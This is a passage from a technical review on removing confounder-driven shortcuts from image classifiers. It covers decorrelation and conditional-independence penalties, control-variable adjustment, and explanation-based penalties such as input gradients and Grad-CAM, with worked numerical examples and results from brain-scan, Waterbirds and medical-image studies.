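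Here β0 is a constant, f_X is the direct effect of the image and f_B is the direct effect of the confounder. Both effects average zero. A network that receives only the image cannot compute f_B(B), but it can predict it from whatever the image reveals about B. If it minimises the squared error, it learns

f_X(X) + E[f_B(B) | X]

and the second term is the omitted variable bias. It is zero if the confounder has no direct effect, or if the image carries no information about the confounder.

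For yes-or-no labels, the sum describes the log-odds. The marker example already has this form, with f_X = ±1.39 for the sign and f_B = ±2.94 for the marker. Since the marker is visible in the image, the network can predict the marker's contribution perfectly and includes all of it in its output.

An image only partly reveals other confounders, such as age. Suppose the image provides a single measurement X, the shrinkage of some brain region. X and age B are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.6, and a risk score Y equals X + 2B plus noise. The average age at a given X is 0.6X, so a network that receives only X learns X + 2 × 0.6X = 2.2X, which more than doubles the effect of the shrinkage.

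### What decorrelation removes

Some of the image's direct effect may itself go together with the confounder. Age may shrink the brain region, and the shrinkage may then raise the risk. Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore split f_X into two parts:

- the mediated effect, E[f_X(X) | B], which one could predict from the confounder alone
- the residual effect, f_X(X) − E[f_X(X) | B], which is what remains

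In the shrinkage example these are 0.6B and X − 0.6B.

An output is decorrelated from B if its average is the same at every value of B. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that every decorrelated output is at least as close to the residual effect as to the direct effect. The two mean squared distances differ by the average square of the mediated effect. Decorrelation thus changes the target by discarding the mediated effect, even if age-related shrinkage helps to predict the disease.

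The usual methods can also miss the residual effect. One regresses the confounder out of a finished network's predictions. In the example, this turns 2.2X into 2.2 × (X − 0.6B), which is uncorrelated with age but still 2.2 times too steep, because the network learned the wrong slope before the correction.

Adversarial training avoids that bias because it acts while the network is learning. But the network then has to build a decorrelated output from the image alone. In the example, every function of X except a constant has an average that changes with age, so the network must give up the shrinkage altogether. (A real scan has many features, and the network could keep those that are unrelated to age.)

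A visible artefact is the favourable case. If the image determines the confounder, as it does with a pen mark next to a suspicious mole, both methods recover the residual effect exactly. The marker example shows how little harm this can do. Marked images have average log-odds of 3.69 under the best predictor, and unmarked ones −3.69. Subtracting these averages leaves the following:

| | Marker present | Marker absent |
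|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| Sign absent | −2.14 | −0.64 |

The predicted class now follows the sign in all four cases, so the accuracy is 80% on any test set. The probabilities are still wrong, because a patient with the sign gets 65% with the marker and 89% without it, while the unconfounded model gives 80% in both cases. Accuracy is much higher than the 54% under unconditional independence in the previous section because decorrelation only equalises the averages and doesn't constrain the shares of positive predictions.

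The marker has a "mediated" effect in this calculation even though it does not cause the sign. The definition is purely statistical, as Pfeuffer and colleagues point out, and covers any association between the signal and the confounder, whatever its cause.

### Adding the confounder to the model

The alternative is to give the model the confounder as a control variable. Pfeuffer and colleagues do this only in the network's last layer, in four steps:

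1. Train the network on images alone, using one part of the training data.
2. Run the other images through it and record the features φ(X) that feed its last layer.
3. On these other images, fit the label to the features and the confounder together. A ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared feature weights, keeps the fit stable.
4. For a new image, compute the prediction at every confounder value in the training data and take the average.

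For a continuous label, the feature weights in step 3 are

(ΦᵀMΦ + λI)⁻¹ ΦᵀMy

where Φ is the table of centred features, y is the list of centred labels, I is the identity matrix and M removes whatever the confounder can predict. A feature therefore earns weight only by explaining differences in the label that age does not explain. For yes-or-no labels, an algorithm repeats a weighted version of this calculation until the result settles.

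In the shrinkage example, the regression finds a slope of 1 for X and 2 for age. Averaging over age then leaves X plus a constant, which is the direct effect. The corrected estimate still includes the mediated effect, but one can regress age out of it afterwards if the application requires it. Because of step 4, the user does not need to know a new patient's age.

One could instead train the whole network and the age term together. The trouble is that a large network can reproduce the age effect from the images, and the training loss is the same whichever term carries it. Statisticians call this concurvity. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the estimated image effect is at most

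(error of the combined prediction) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the highest correlation that any function of the image can have with any function of the confounder. At ρ = 0.6 the error can grow by a factor of 1.6, at 0.95 by a factor of 10, and at 1 there is no limit. So a visible artefact, the favourable case for decorrelation, is the worst case for a control variable. The data cannot settle how much of the marker's effect belongs to the image, and only the residual effect can still be estimated.

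A test of the method used artificial images with three groups of stripes. The confounder influenced the brightness of the first two groups, but only the second of these affected the outcome. The third group affected the outcome independently of the confounder. Without the control variable, the error in the image effect did not change as the training set grew, and it was larger for stronger confounders. With the control variable, the error shrank towards zero.

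The method depends on an accurate record of the confounder, though. Noise in the record left a bias that more data did not reduce. When the confounder had a wave-shaped effect and the model allowed only a straight line, the bias grew with more data, because the network got better at learning from the images the part of the effect that the line missed.

### The brain-scan experiment

Pfeuffer and colleagues then trained networks to predict high alcohol consumption from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had 14,617 scans for training and 4,505 for testing. To control the confounding, they drew artificial combinations of sex, age and drinking, and picked the real participant who best matched each one.

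The signal was a difference of 2 between the sexes in the log-odds of heavy drinking. In the confounded training sets, the log-odds also fell by 2 for each increase of roughly one standard deviation in age. Age had no effect in the balanced training sets or the test sets. Each training set had 5,000 scans and each test set had 2,500, and the researchers repeated the experiment over five splits of the data.

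Plain training reached an AUROC of 0.702 with balanced training data and 0.614 with confounded data. The table shows how much of this gap each method closed. Predictions that depended on age were averaged over the training ages before scoring.

| Method, trained on confounded data | AUROC on balanced data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Age as an extra input to the whole network | 0.612 | −2% |
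| Regressing age out of the predictions | 0.614 | 0% |
| Regressing age out of the features, then refitting the last layer | 0.624 | 11% |
| Control variable, same scans for both stages | 0.635 | 24% |
| Erasing all linear traces of age from the features (LEACE) | 0.642 | 32% |
| Control variable, separate halves | 0.666 | 59% |
| Retraining the last layer on groups balanced by age and label | 0.672 | 66% |
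| Control variable, two halves swapped and averaged | 0.685 | 81% |
| Control variable, three parts rotated and averaged | 0.686 | 82% |

Training the network on 2,500 scans and fitting the regression on the other 2,500 gave a much better result than using all 5,000 scans in both stages. A network overfits its training labels, so on those scans its features already account for differences in drinking that really go with age, which leaves too little for the age term in the regression to explain. Cross-fitting uses all the data by swapping the halves and averaging the two models.

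Part of that last improvement probably comes from averaging several networks, which also helps when there is no confounding. The three-part version scored 0.710 after balanced training, and it closed 75% of the gap when measured against that score.

Averaging over age was just as necessary. Before this step, the three-part model scored 0.560 on the balanced test set, worse than plain training, because its predictions still contained the age effect from the confounded data.

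The experiment is stronger evidence for the control-variable method than against dependence penalties. None of the rival methods adds such a penalty during training or aims at independence given the label. The researchers also drew sex and age independently, so almost none of the intended signal was mediated by age, and regressing age out could remove little of it. The weak results for regressing age out must therefore come mostly from remaining bias, and the experiment hardly tests the loss of useful age-related information. Sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73 in this design, so the networks may have used little else from the scans.

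### Does conditioning on the label solve the problem?

The proof about decorrelation concerns averages over everyone with the same confounder value, whatever their label. It does not cover CIRCE or DISCO, which penalise dependence on the confounder among examples with the same label, although Pfeuffer and colleagues count CIRCE among the methods they criticise.

Conditional independence can have the same kind of drawback. For example, let Y and B be independent fair coin flips, and let the only input be their sum, X = Y + B. X could represent the darkness of a region in a scan, where disease and old age each darken the region by one step.

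| Y (disease) | B (old age) | X (darkness) | Unconfounded model's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

The unconfounded model classifies half the cases correctly with certainty and performs at chance on the other half, so its accuracy is 75%. But its output depends on age among people with the same label. Among those with the disease, its output is 50% for the young and 100% for the old.

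Conditional independence rules this out. The two healthy rows must have the same output, so the classifier must treat X = 0 and X = 1 alike. The two diseased rows must also have the same output, so it must treat X = 1 and X = 2 alike. The output is then the same for every input, and the accuracy is 50%. Random outputs don't help, because the same argument applies to their distributions. Dropping the condition on the label doesn't help either, because independence then forces X = 0 and X = 2 to have the same output, which again gives 50% accuracy.

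The example needs no correction. If B matched Y in 95% of the training cases, X = 1 would still be equally likely under both labels, and training without the penalty would still produce the predictions in the table. Training on confounded data therefore gives the same model as training on unconfounded data, and the penalty can only make it worse. With DISCO and training data in which Y and B are independent, the constant output has the lowest total loss once λ exceeds 0.43, which is below the minimum of 0.44 that the marker example needed.

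This kind of collapse also happens in practice. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the confounder. A moderate conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, BERT gave the same answer to every input, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

The coin-flip and marker examples differ in whether the input reveals the true signal separately from the confounder. The sign is visible with or without the marker, but in the coin-flip example Y can't be recovered from X = 1. Makar and D'Amour assume that the signal is fully recoverable when they prove that the best predictor with a stable error uses only the true signal. They consider this assumption plausible for pneumonia and sex, which interact little in a chest X-ray. They reject it for heart conditions and age in an electrocardiogram,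 because the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

Veitch and colleagues give an example from film reviews, where the genre is the confounder and the rating is the label. Suppose that Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. His name then helps predict the rating, but only in combination with the genre. A counterfactually invariant classifier has to ignore such features even if they are useful in every population. They prove that the best invariant classifier therefore does not always have the lowest worst-case error. It does if the link between genre and rating is purely spurious and the paper's other conditions, including overlap, hold. Purely spurious means that, once the genre is known, such features add no information about the rating beyond what the rest of the text provides.

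A confounder can also affect how informative an image is about its label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be read as describing two scanners. A finding indicates the correct label 90% of the time on one scanner and is pure noise on the other. Each image shows which scanner took it, and in unconfounded data each scanner takes half the images of each class.

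The best predictor uses the finding on the good scanner and guesses on the bad one, and is 70% accurate. Its output depends on the scanner even when the label is fixed, so it violates conditional independence. Since no classifier can beat guessing on the bad scanner, one that satisfies conditional independence must also guess on the good scanner, which lowers its accuracy to 50%. The best predictor was also safe to use, because its accuracy never falls below 50% however the link between scanner and disease changes.

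Puli and colleagues propose a different condition that permits this predictor. In unconfounded data, the label should be independent of the confounder given the features that the classifier uses, so that also knowing the confounder would not improve the prediction. They prove that a classifier with this property, fitted to unconfounded or suitably reweighted data, does at least as well as one without any input, however the label and confounder are linked. In training, however, they use a stricter condition, equivalent to combining the two independence requirements, because under the looser one the optimiser can get stuck on features that reflect only the confounder.

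### Using the confounder to read the image

The coin-flip problem disappears if the classifier may use B. Since Y = X − B, knowing both numbers gives the label with certainty.

In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) regresses each feature of a trained network on the label and the recorded confounder together, then subtracts only the confounder's part. In the example, both slopes are 1, so X − B leaves exactly Y.

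Regressing on the confounder alone would remove too much. If B matched Y in 95% of the training cases, its slope would be 1.9, because B would also predict the label, leaving Y − 0.9B. Chaibub Neto tested his correction on images of digits and clothes whose colour was correlated with the label. Accuracy held up when this correlation weakened in the test data, but when the correlation stayed the same, accuracy was lower than without the correction. Unlike penalties, the correction also requires the confounder's value for every new image.

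The control-variable method needs the confounder's value only during training. In the coin-flip example, it finds Y = X − B even from heavily confounded data, as long as some exceptions occur. Averaging over a B that is 1 half the time gives X − 0.5. This is below 0.5 for X = 0, equal to 0.5 for X = 1 and above 0.5 for X = 2, so the predicted classes match those of the unconfounded model. The method works here because the contributions of X and B are additive. In the scanner example the contributions are not additive, because the scanner changes what the finding means. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

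### The case for stability

The coin-flip example is extreme because real images contain many measurements. If a second measurement gave Y − B, adding it to the first would give 2Y, and a classifier could satisfy conditional independence without losing any information about Y. Puli and colleagues tested a noisy version of this, with one measurement that rose with the confounder and a much noisier one that fell with it. Plain training scored 84% on data like the training set and 39% when the link between confounder and label was reversed. Their method scored 58% on the reversed data, close to the 62% of the best linear combination that cancels the confounder.

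Defenders of conditional independence can also question whether the unconfounded model is the right standard. That model is the best predictor for one population, in which label and confounder are independent, whereas conditional independence keeps the expected error the same however the two are related. In the coin-flip example, this stability isn't worth the lost accuracy. The unconfounded model is 97.5% accurate when B matches Y in 95% of cases, 75% when they are independent and 52.5% when they match in only 5%, while the constant output is always 50% accurate.

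Making a classifier ignore the confounder looks more worthwhile if the confounder affects the image more than the disease does. Suppose the only input is a dark spot, which appears in all old patients with the disease, 60% of old healthy patients, 40% of young patients with the disease and no young healthy ones. With unconfounded data, the best rule is to call a patient diseased if the spot is present, which is right 70% of the time. If young healthy and old diseased patients together make up only 5% of the test cases, the rule's accuracy falls to 43%, while a constant output still scores 50%. Puli and colleagues show that the same can happen with continuous data. A model fitted to perfectly unconfounded data can do worse than one without any input once the link between the confounder and the disease changes.

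A hospital that expects the link to vanish would therefore want the unconfounded model, while one that fears a reversal has a reason to give up some accuracy on balanced data for stability. Adjusting the penalty's strength λ allows compromises between the two, but someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Kavak and colleagues allow reliable mediators to be exempted from the penalty. This partly addresses the complaint about lost information, and the guarantee of stability still holds for the remaining attributes. However, the exemption covers only attributes that lie between the disease and the image. Age is a common cause in their framework, so it stays in the penalty, and a network that cannot separate the effects of age and disease on the same brain region has to lose some of that region's information about the disease.

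## Can a classifier be corrected by penalising its explanations?

The dependence penalties need the confounder's value for every training image, and they fail without overlap. Sometimes a person can instead mark where the confounder is in the image. A hospital tag, for example, sits at the edge of an X-ray, away from the disease. A penalty that makes the classifier insensitive to the tag's pixels can work even without overlap, when every diseased image has a tag and no healthy one does, because it uses the tag's location rather than the labels to distinguish the tag from the disease.

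### Penalising the input gradient

A classifier's input gradient lists how fast its output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, treat this list as an explanation of the prediction and penalise the parts that a person has marked as irrelevant. Apart from a small standard penalty on large weights, their loss is

sum over images n of cross-entropy + λ × sum over n and pixels d of (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

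Here ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and the mask A_nd is 1 where pixel d of image n should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The penalty shrinks irrelevant gradients rather than enlarging relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

Suppose an image has four pixels. Pixel 1 shows the sign from the marker example and pixel 4 shows the marker, each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The other two pixels are noise. The best predictor on the confounded training data has log-odds of 1.39x₁ + 2.94x₄, and the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1). With two classes, the derivative in the penalty is (1 − 2p) × w_d, where p is the predicted probability of disease and w_d is the pixel's weight. If the sign and marker are both present, p is 0.987 and the derivatives are

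(−1.35, 0, 0, −2.87)

The mask removes the first number, so the penalty for this image is 2.87² = 8.2. The best predictor's penalty averages 7.2 over the training images and the sign-only classifier's is zero, so the sign-only classifier has the lower total loss once λ exceeds 0.34/7.2, or about 0.05.

The logarithm matters because the gradient of the probability itself, p(1 − p) × w_d, nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. For the same image, the squared gradient at the marker would be 0.0014, so a classifier that confidently relied on the marker would receive almost no penalty.

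At any finite λ, the optimum keeps a little weight on the marker. The penalty grows with the square of this weight, so a tiny weight adds almost no penalty but still improves the training predictions. With a large enough λ, the remaining weight is too small to override the sign.

Confounded validation data are a poor guide to choosing λ, so Ross and colleagues raised λ until the prediction loss and the penalty were similar in size. They found that being off by a factor of ten hardly mattered, but a much larger λ reduced the classifier to guessing.

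"Right for the Right Reasons" tests the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with a grey square in a random corner of each. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, while the same network reached 96% on ordinary MNIST. When the penalty was applied using masks that marked the squares, the network matched its ordinary MNIST score. This is a favourable case, because the masks were exact and the squares lay away from the digits.

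Another experiment used tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Both rules classified every image correctly. Plain training always led to the corner rule, and masks over the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every training batch included some masked images.

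### The cost of second derivatives, and a loophole

To reduce the penalty, training needs its derivative with respect to every weight. Since the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, the computer has to differentiate twice. In the four-pixel example, the derivative of (1 − 2p)w₄ with respect to w₄ is

(1 − 2p) − 2p(1 − p)x₄w₄

The second term appears because changing the weight also changes p. In a deep network, the software has to calculate the input gradient layer by layer, store the intermediate results, and then differentiate through the whole calculation. This takes much less time and memory than building a full table of second derivatives, but it still adds to both at every training step.

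A small gradient also doesn't guarantee that a pixel is irrelevant. Let r(u) be u for positive u and zero otherwise, which is a common building block of neural networks. If a marker pixel x is 0 without the marker and 1 with it, a network could compute

r(3x − 1) − r(3x − 2)

A penalty on the gradient can miss a classifier's reliance on a marker, because the gradient describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly rather than removing the marker. For example, a classifier could rely entirely on a quantity that is 0 when the marker is absent and 1 when it is present, and receive no penalty because the quantity's slope is zero at both values.

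In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) warn that methods based on annotated masks may let the confounder re-emerge in deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They penalise the network's internal activations instead, which also reduces training time and memory use.

### Comparing the explanations of two classifiers

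Drawing masks for thousands of images is slow. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) replaces the masks with a second classifier that learns to predict the confounder. Its penalty discourages the label classifier from using the same image regions as the confounder classifier. Like the dependence penalties, the method needs recorded confounder values.

The explanations come from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces many activation maps, which are coarse grids showing where particular features appear. Each training step works as follows:

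1. The label network predicts the label and the confounder network predicts the confounder, which gives two cross-entropy losses.
2. For each network, Grad-CAM takes the score of the correct answer and averages its derivative over all positions in each activation map. This average is the map's weight.
3. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
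4. A similarity measure compares the two heatmaps.
5. Both networks change their weights to reduce the total loss.

The total loss is

label loss + λ_c × confounder loss + λ_sim × similarity of the heatmaps

Training treats the Grad-CAM weights as constants and changes only the activation maps, which avoids second derivatives.

Suppose that for one image the label heatmap is (1, 0.2, 0, 0.8) and the confounder heatmap is (0, 0, 0.1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.61, on a scale from 0 for heatmaps that don't overlap to 1 for proportional ones. It falls to zero if the label network stops using the fourth region. Medina and colleagues also use the negative mean absolute difference, which would fall from −0.375 to −0.575. But this measure is lowest when the label heatmap is (1, 1, 1, 0), so it also rewards the label network for using every region that the confounder network uses little or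 not at all, whether or not the region is relevant.

The penalty changes the confounder network too. That network could reduce the similarity by moving its own heatmap away from the confounder, and only its prediction loss discourages this.

Medina and colleagues used five image tasks:

- **Coloured MNIST:** the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. The digit's colour goes with the label in training, and the link is reversed in the test set.
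- **Waterbirds:** these are the familiar bird photographs, with the background as the confounder.
- **CelebA:** the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the confounder is gender.
- **Spawrious, easy and hard:** these computer-generated pictures show dog breeds against different backgrounds, and the pairings of breed and background change in the test set.

The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. GroupDRO, a competing method, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The eX2L column shows results with the absolute difference as the similarity measure.

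| Task | Plain training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 33.0 / 25.1 | 66.1 / 63.8 | 69.0 / 67.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 / 23.7 | 90.5 / 86.0 | 89.6 / 87.5 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 39.6 | 91.9 / 84.1 | 90.8 / 82.6 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 / 84.1 | 95.1 / 90.3 | 94.3 / 88.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 / 54.9 | 77.7 / 54.4 | 82.2 / 66.3 |

The study has no unconfounded model to compare against, so these scores don't show how much of the gap was closed. Coloured MNIST does have a known ceiling. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can't be expected to score above 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

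The improvement over plain training also overstates the penalty's effect, because eX2L draws its training batches evenly from all available combinations of label and confounder, whereas plain training used the original proportions. If all combinations occur, balanced sampling alone removes the link between label and confounder, just as reweighting does. In a preliminary comparison, Medina and colleagues ran eX2L with the original proportions, and its worst-group accuracy on validation data was 5% on Coloured MNIST and 53% on Waterbirds, compared with 66% and 86% with balanced sampling. They did not test plain training with balanced sampling, which would have isolated the penalty's contribution.

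GroupDRO is a fairer comparison because it used the same even sampling. The two methods differ little in worst-group accuracy on most tasks, and eX2L does worse on CelebA and the easy version of Spawrious. On the hard version, however, eX2L leads by 12 points. Each breed there appears against only two backgrounds in training, so many combinations are missing and even sampling can't remove the correlation between breed and background. A penalty on image regions can still help, because the dog and the background are in different parts of the image.

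That result is unstable, however. The standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 points, and other similarity measures gave worst-group accuracies as low as 38%. With a stronger network, ConvNeXt-Base, the advantage over GroupDRO shrank to 2.8 points. eX2L also took almost twice as long to train as the other methods.

Medina and colleagues also measured how much the label network's features differed between land and water backgrounds on Waterbirds, using a linear version of the maximum mean discrepancy. The result was 144 after plain training, 128 with GroupDRO and 20 with eX2L. So the penalty seems to remove information about the background, though accuracy was barely higher than GroupDRO's.

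### Do saliency maps show what a classifier uses?

Penalising a heatmap makes sense only if the heatmap reflects how much the classifier relies on each region. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for five popular saliency-map methods. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks.

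They trained a convolutional network on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUROC on each kind of test data.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

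The confounded networks relied on the watermark, since they lost 0.133 when it stopped being informative, while the networks trained on balanced data lost almost nothing. A good saliency map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks.

To check this, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. For watermarked cats, one of the methods, Integrated Gradients, gave 1.89 for the confounded networks, 1.72 for the balanced ones and 2.44 for those trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which uses no classifier, gave 1.79. Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

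This may be partly because some maps use the pixel values. For a linear classifier and a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a score equal to its weight times its brightness. A bright watermark therefore raises the score even if the weight stays the same. In line with this, when Clark and colleagues recoded the images so that bright pixels had low values, two of the methods gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark.

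A penalty on these maps could therefore apply to a conspicuous feature that the classifier never learned to use as a shortcut. This objection is weaker for the penalty of Ross and colleagues, because the gradient of the log-odds in a linear classifier is just the weight, so brightness can't inflate it directly. But Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by activations, and a conspicuous object may produce strong activations in both of eX2L's networks whether or not it is a confounder.

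Medina and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because earlier research found that its output depends on what a network has learned, whereas many other methods behave like edge detectors. That choice is reasonable, but the finding doesn't show that Grad-CAM can distinguish a confounder from a harmless object. Clark and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor raw input gradients, and they used only one type of network, with default settings for the saliency methods.

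Penalising a classifier's explanation maps may still improve it, even if the maps are unreliable for diagnosis. Showing this requires measuring accuracy on data where the confounder no longer predicts the label. Training optimises the heatmap directly, so the heatmap may move onto the right object without the classifier improving.

### When the confounder and the signal share pixels

Penalties on image regions work best when the confounder is in a separate part of the image from the feature the classifier should use. On CelebA, the same hair can reveal both hair colour and gender, so the heatmaps for the two should overlap even in a classifier that uses only hair colour. Medina and colleagues argue that cosine similarity works better with such overlap than the absolute difference does. Worst-group accuracy was higher with cosine similarity, at 84.1% against 82.6%, but scores varied between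 runs by about as much as this difference.

eX2L performed well on Coloured MNIST, although colour and shape occupy the same strokes. This was probably due mostly to even sampling, since the method did so badly without it.

Scanner noise or a patient's sex can affect the whole image. Suppose one scanner adds 1 to all four pixels of an image, while disease adds 1 to the first pixel only. The average brightness, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4, reveals the scanner. A good disease detector subtracts the scanner's contribution:

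x₁ − (x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/3

The scanner affects every pixel, so a mask of the pixels it affects covers the whole image. The sum of squared gradients is then 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 for average brightness, which detects the scanner, and 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 1.33 for the disease detector. The penalty is therefore lower for the scanner detector, although each detector's output rises by 1 when its target is present.

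Clark and colleagues created a similar problem with real photographs by linking the brightness of whole images to whether they showed animals or vehicles. Networks trained on this confounded data scored an AUROC of 0.968 on confounded data and 0.643 on balanced data, where networks trained on balanced data scored 0.891. This loss is larger than the one the watermark caused, and there is no region to mask because the brightness of the whole image is the confounder.

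Even a watermark can be hard to mask if it is translucent. The pixels it covers still show part of the animal, and a network may need to estimate the watermark's contribution to subtract it. Clark and colleagues point out that penalising a network for using the watermark this way could needlessly lower its accuracy.

### Penalising a direction inside the network

In the scanner example, the confounder is a pattern of change across the image, h = (1, 1, 1, 1), rather than a particular region. A suitable penalty is the square of the dot product of the gradient and h. It is 1 for average brightness and 0 for the disease detector, so it penalises only the classifier that relies on the scanner's effect.

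*From Hope to Safety* (2023) applies this idea to the features inside a network. If a(x) is the list of features at some layer, f is the output calculated from them, and h is the direction in which the features change when the confounder appears, the penalty is

(∇_a f(a(x)) · h)²

This measures how much the output changes after a small step along h. One can also apply it only to selected classes, for instance if ink affects the melanoma score but no other. The layers up to and including the one that produces a(x) must stay frozen during this fine-tuning, because h would lose its meaning if the features changed.

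The result depends on a good estimate of h. A simple estimate is the difference between the average features of images with and without the confounder, but this can include the true signal. In the marker example, the sign appears in 77% of marked images and 23% of unmarked ones. If the first feature records the sign and the second records the marker, the estimated direction is (0.54, 1). An output that uses the sign but is insensitive to this direction has to count the marker as evidence against disease. Taking the difference among patients with the same label gives (0, 1), the correct direction.

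The penalty also covers only one direction at one layer. If the confounder affects the features in several ways, or if its effect varies from image to image, the output can still depend on it. And because the penalty is still on a gradient, it can be small wherever the response is locally flat, even if larger changes in the confounder would change the output.

### Masks made by other models

When a confounder occupies a particular part of the image, pretrained models can now produce the masks. Zhang and colleagues found that their activation penalty still worked well with annotations from such models. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) uses a model that connects images with text to locate the object named by the label. After normal training, a penalty pulls the classifier's activation map towards that object. Yang reports that this outperforms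 normal training on Decoy MNIST, Waterbirds and a set of red meat photographs.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) marks parts of objects instead of whole objects. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a bird's long beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the image. Fine-tuning then raises the classifier's relevance scores inside these areas and lowers them elsewhere, while a third term discourages changes to its original predictions. The fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes.

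The new method was tested on four networks, using ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied positions and against varied backgrounds. For classes left out of the fine-tuning, accuracy rose by an average of 8.0 points on ImageNet-A and 6.5 on ObjectNet. The gains were similar for the classes used in fine-tuning, so the networks had not merely memorised corrections for particular classes. On artificial images of rotated objects, one of the networks scored 40.3% originally, 44.8% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 52.2% with the new method.

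The term that lowers relevance outside the marked parts seems to matter most for misleading photographs. Without it, one network's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1%, compared with 16.1% before fine-tuning. Removing the term that raises relevance inside the marked parts made no difference on ImageNet-A. This fits the decision by Ross and colleagues to shrink irrelevant gradients. However, these test sets differ from ordinary ImageNet in many ways, so the gains don't show how much of the harm the method removed for any particular confounder.

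Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, provide a more direct test, using machine-made masks with the original input-gradient penalty. They select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to produce confident answers. They then cluster the areas with high saliency scores and use GPT-4o to label each cluster as relevant or irrelevant, based on a short description of the class. The irrelevant clusters form the mask.

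The watermark study's objection applies less to this procedure, because the saliency map is only used to pick out areas for GPT-4o to judge. If the map highlights a conspicuous tag that the classifier doesn't use, masking the tag does little harm. But a faint confounder that the map misses would remain. The method also doesn't discover confounders by itself, because the instructions to GPT-4o listed the digit squares, bandages and hospital tags as irrelevant.

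On Decoy MNIST, the machine-made masks gave accuracy close to that of exact masks. Koebler and colleagues then tested two medical tasks, each with test images split evenly among the four combinations of label and confounder. In photographs of skin lesions, coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign training images but in only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. In knee X-rays, hospital tags appeared in 50% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

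| Training | Skin lesions | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 74.0 / 23.0 | 58.8 / 3.0 |
| Penalty with machine-made masks | 74.9 / 44.6 | 59.5 / 19.1 |
| Equal-sized groups, surplus images discarded | 63.8 / 50.9 | 48.7 / 34.6 |

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy, whereas discarding images left the knee classifier no better than guessing overall. Even with the penalty, the classifier was wrong on most images in each task's worst group.

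Better masks helped only a little. For the knee images, GPT-4o correctly rejected 87% of the clusters that contained a tag, and GPT-5 rejected all of them. With GPT-5's masks, the gain in worst-group accuracy rose from 16 to 20 points, but the classifier still got about three quarters of the worst group wrong. Mistakes in judging the clusters were therefore not the main obstacle. More likely causes of the remaining errors are that the clusters covered the tags imperfectly, that only 256 images had masks, or that the penalty left the classifier other ways to use the tags.

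## What can regularisation do when the confounder is not labelled?

The penalties described so far need some information about the confounder, such as its recorded value, a mask over its pixels or a direction in the network's features. Often nobody has collected this information, and sometimes nobody knows that there is a confounder. A penalty can then restrict the classifier in a general way, which may or may not affect the shortcut more than the true signal. Or it can target features with a property that shortcuts often have, such as an unusually strong correlation with the label.

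### Penalties on the size of the weights

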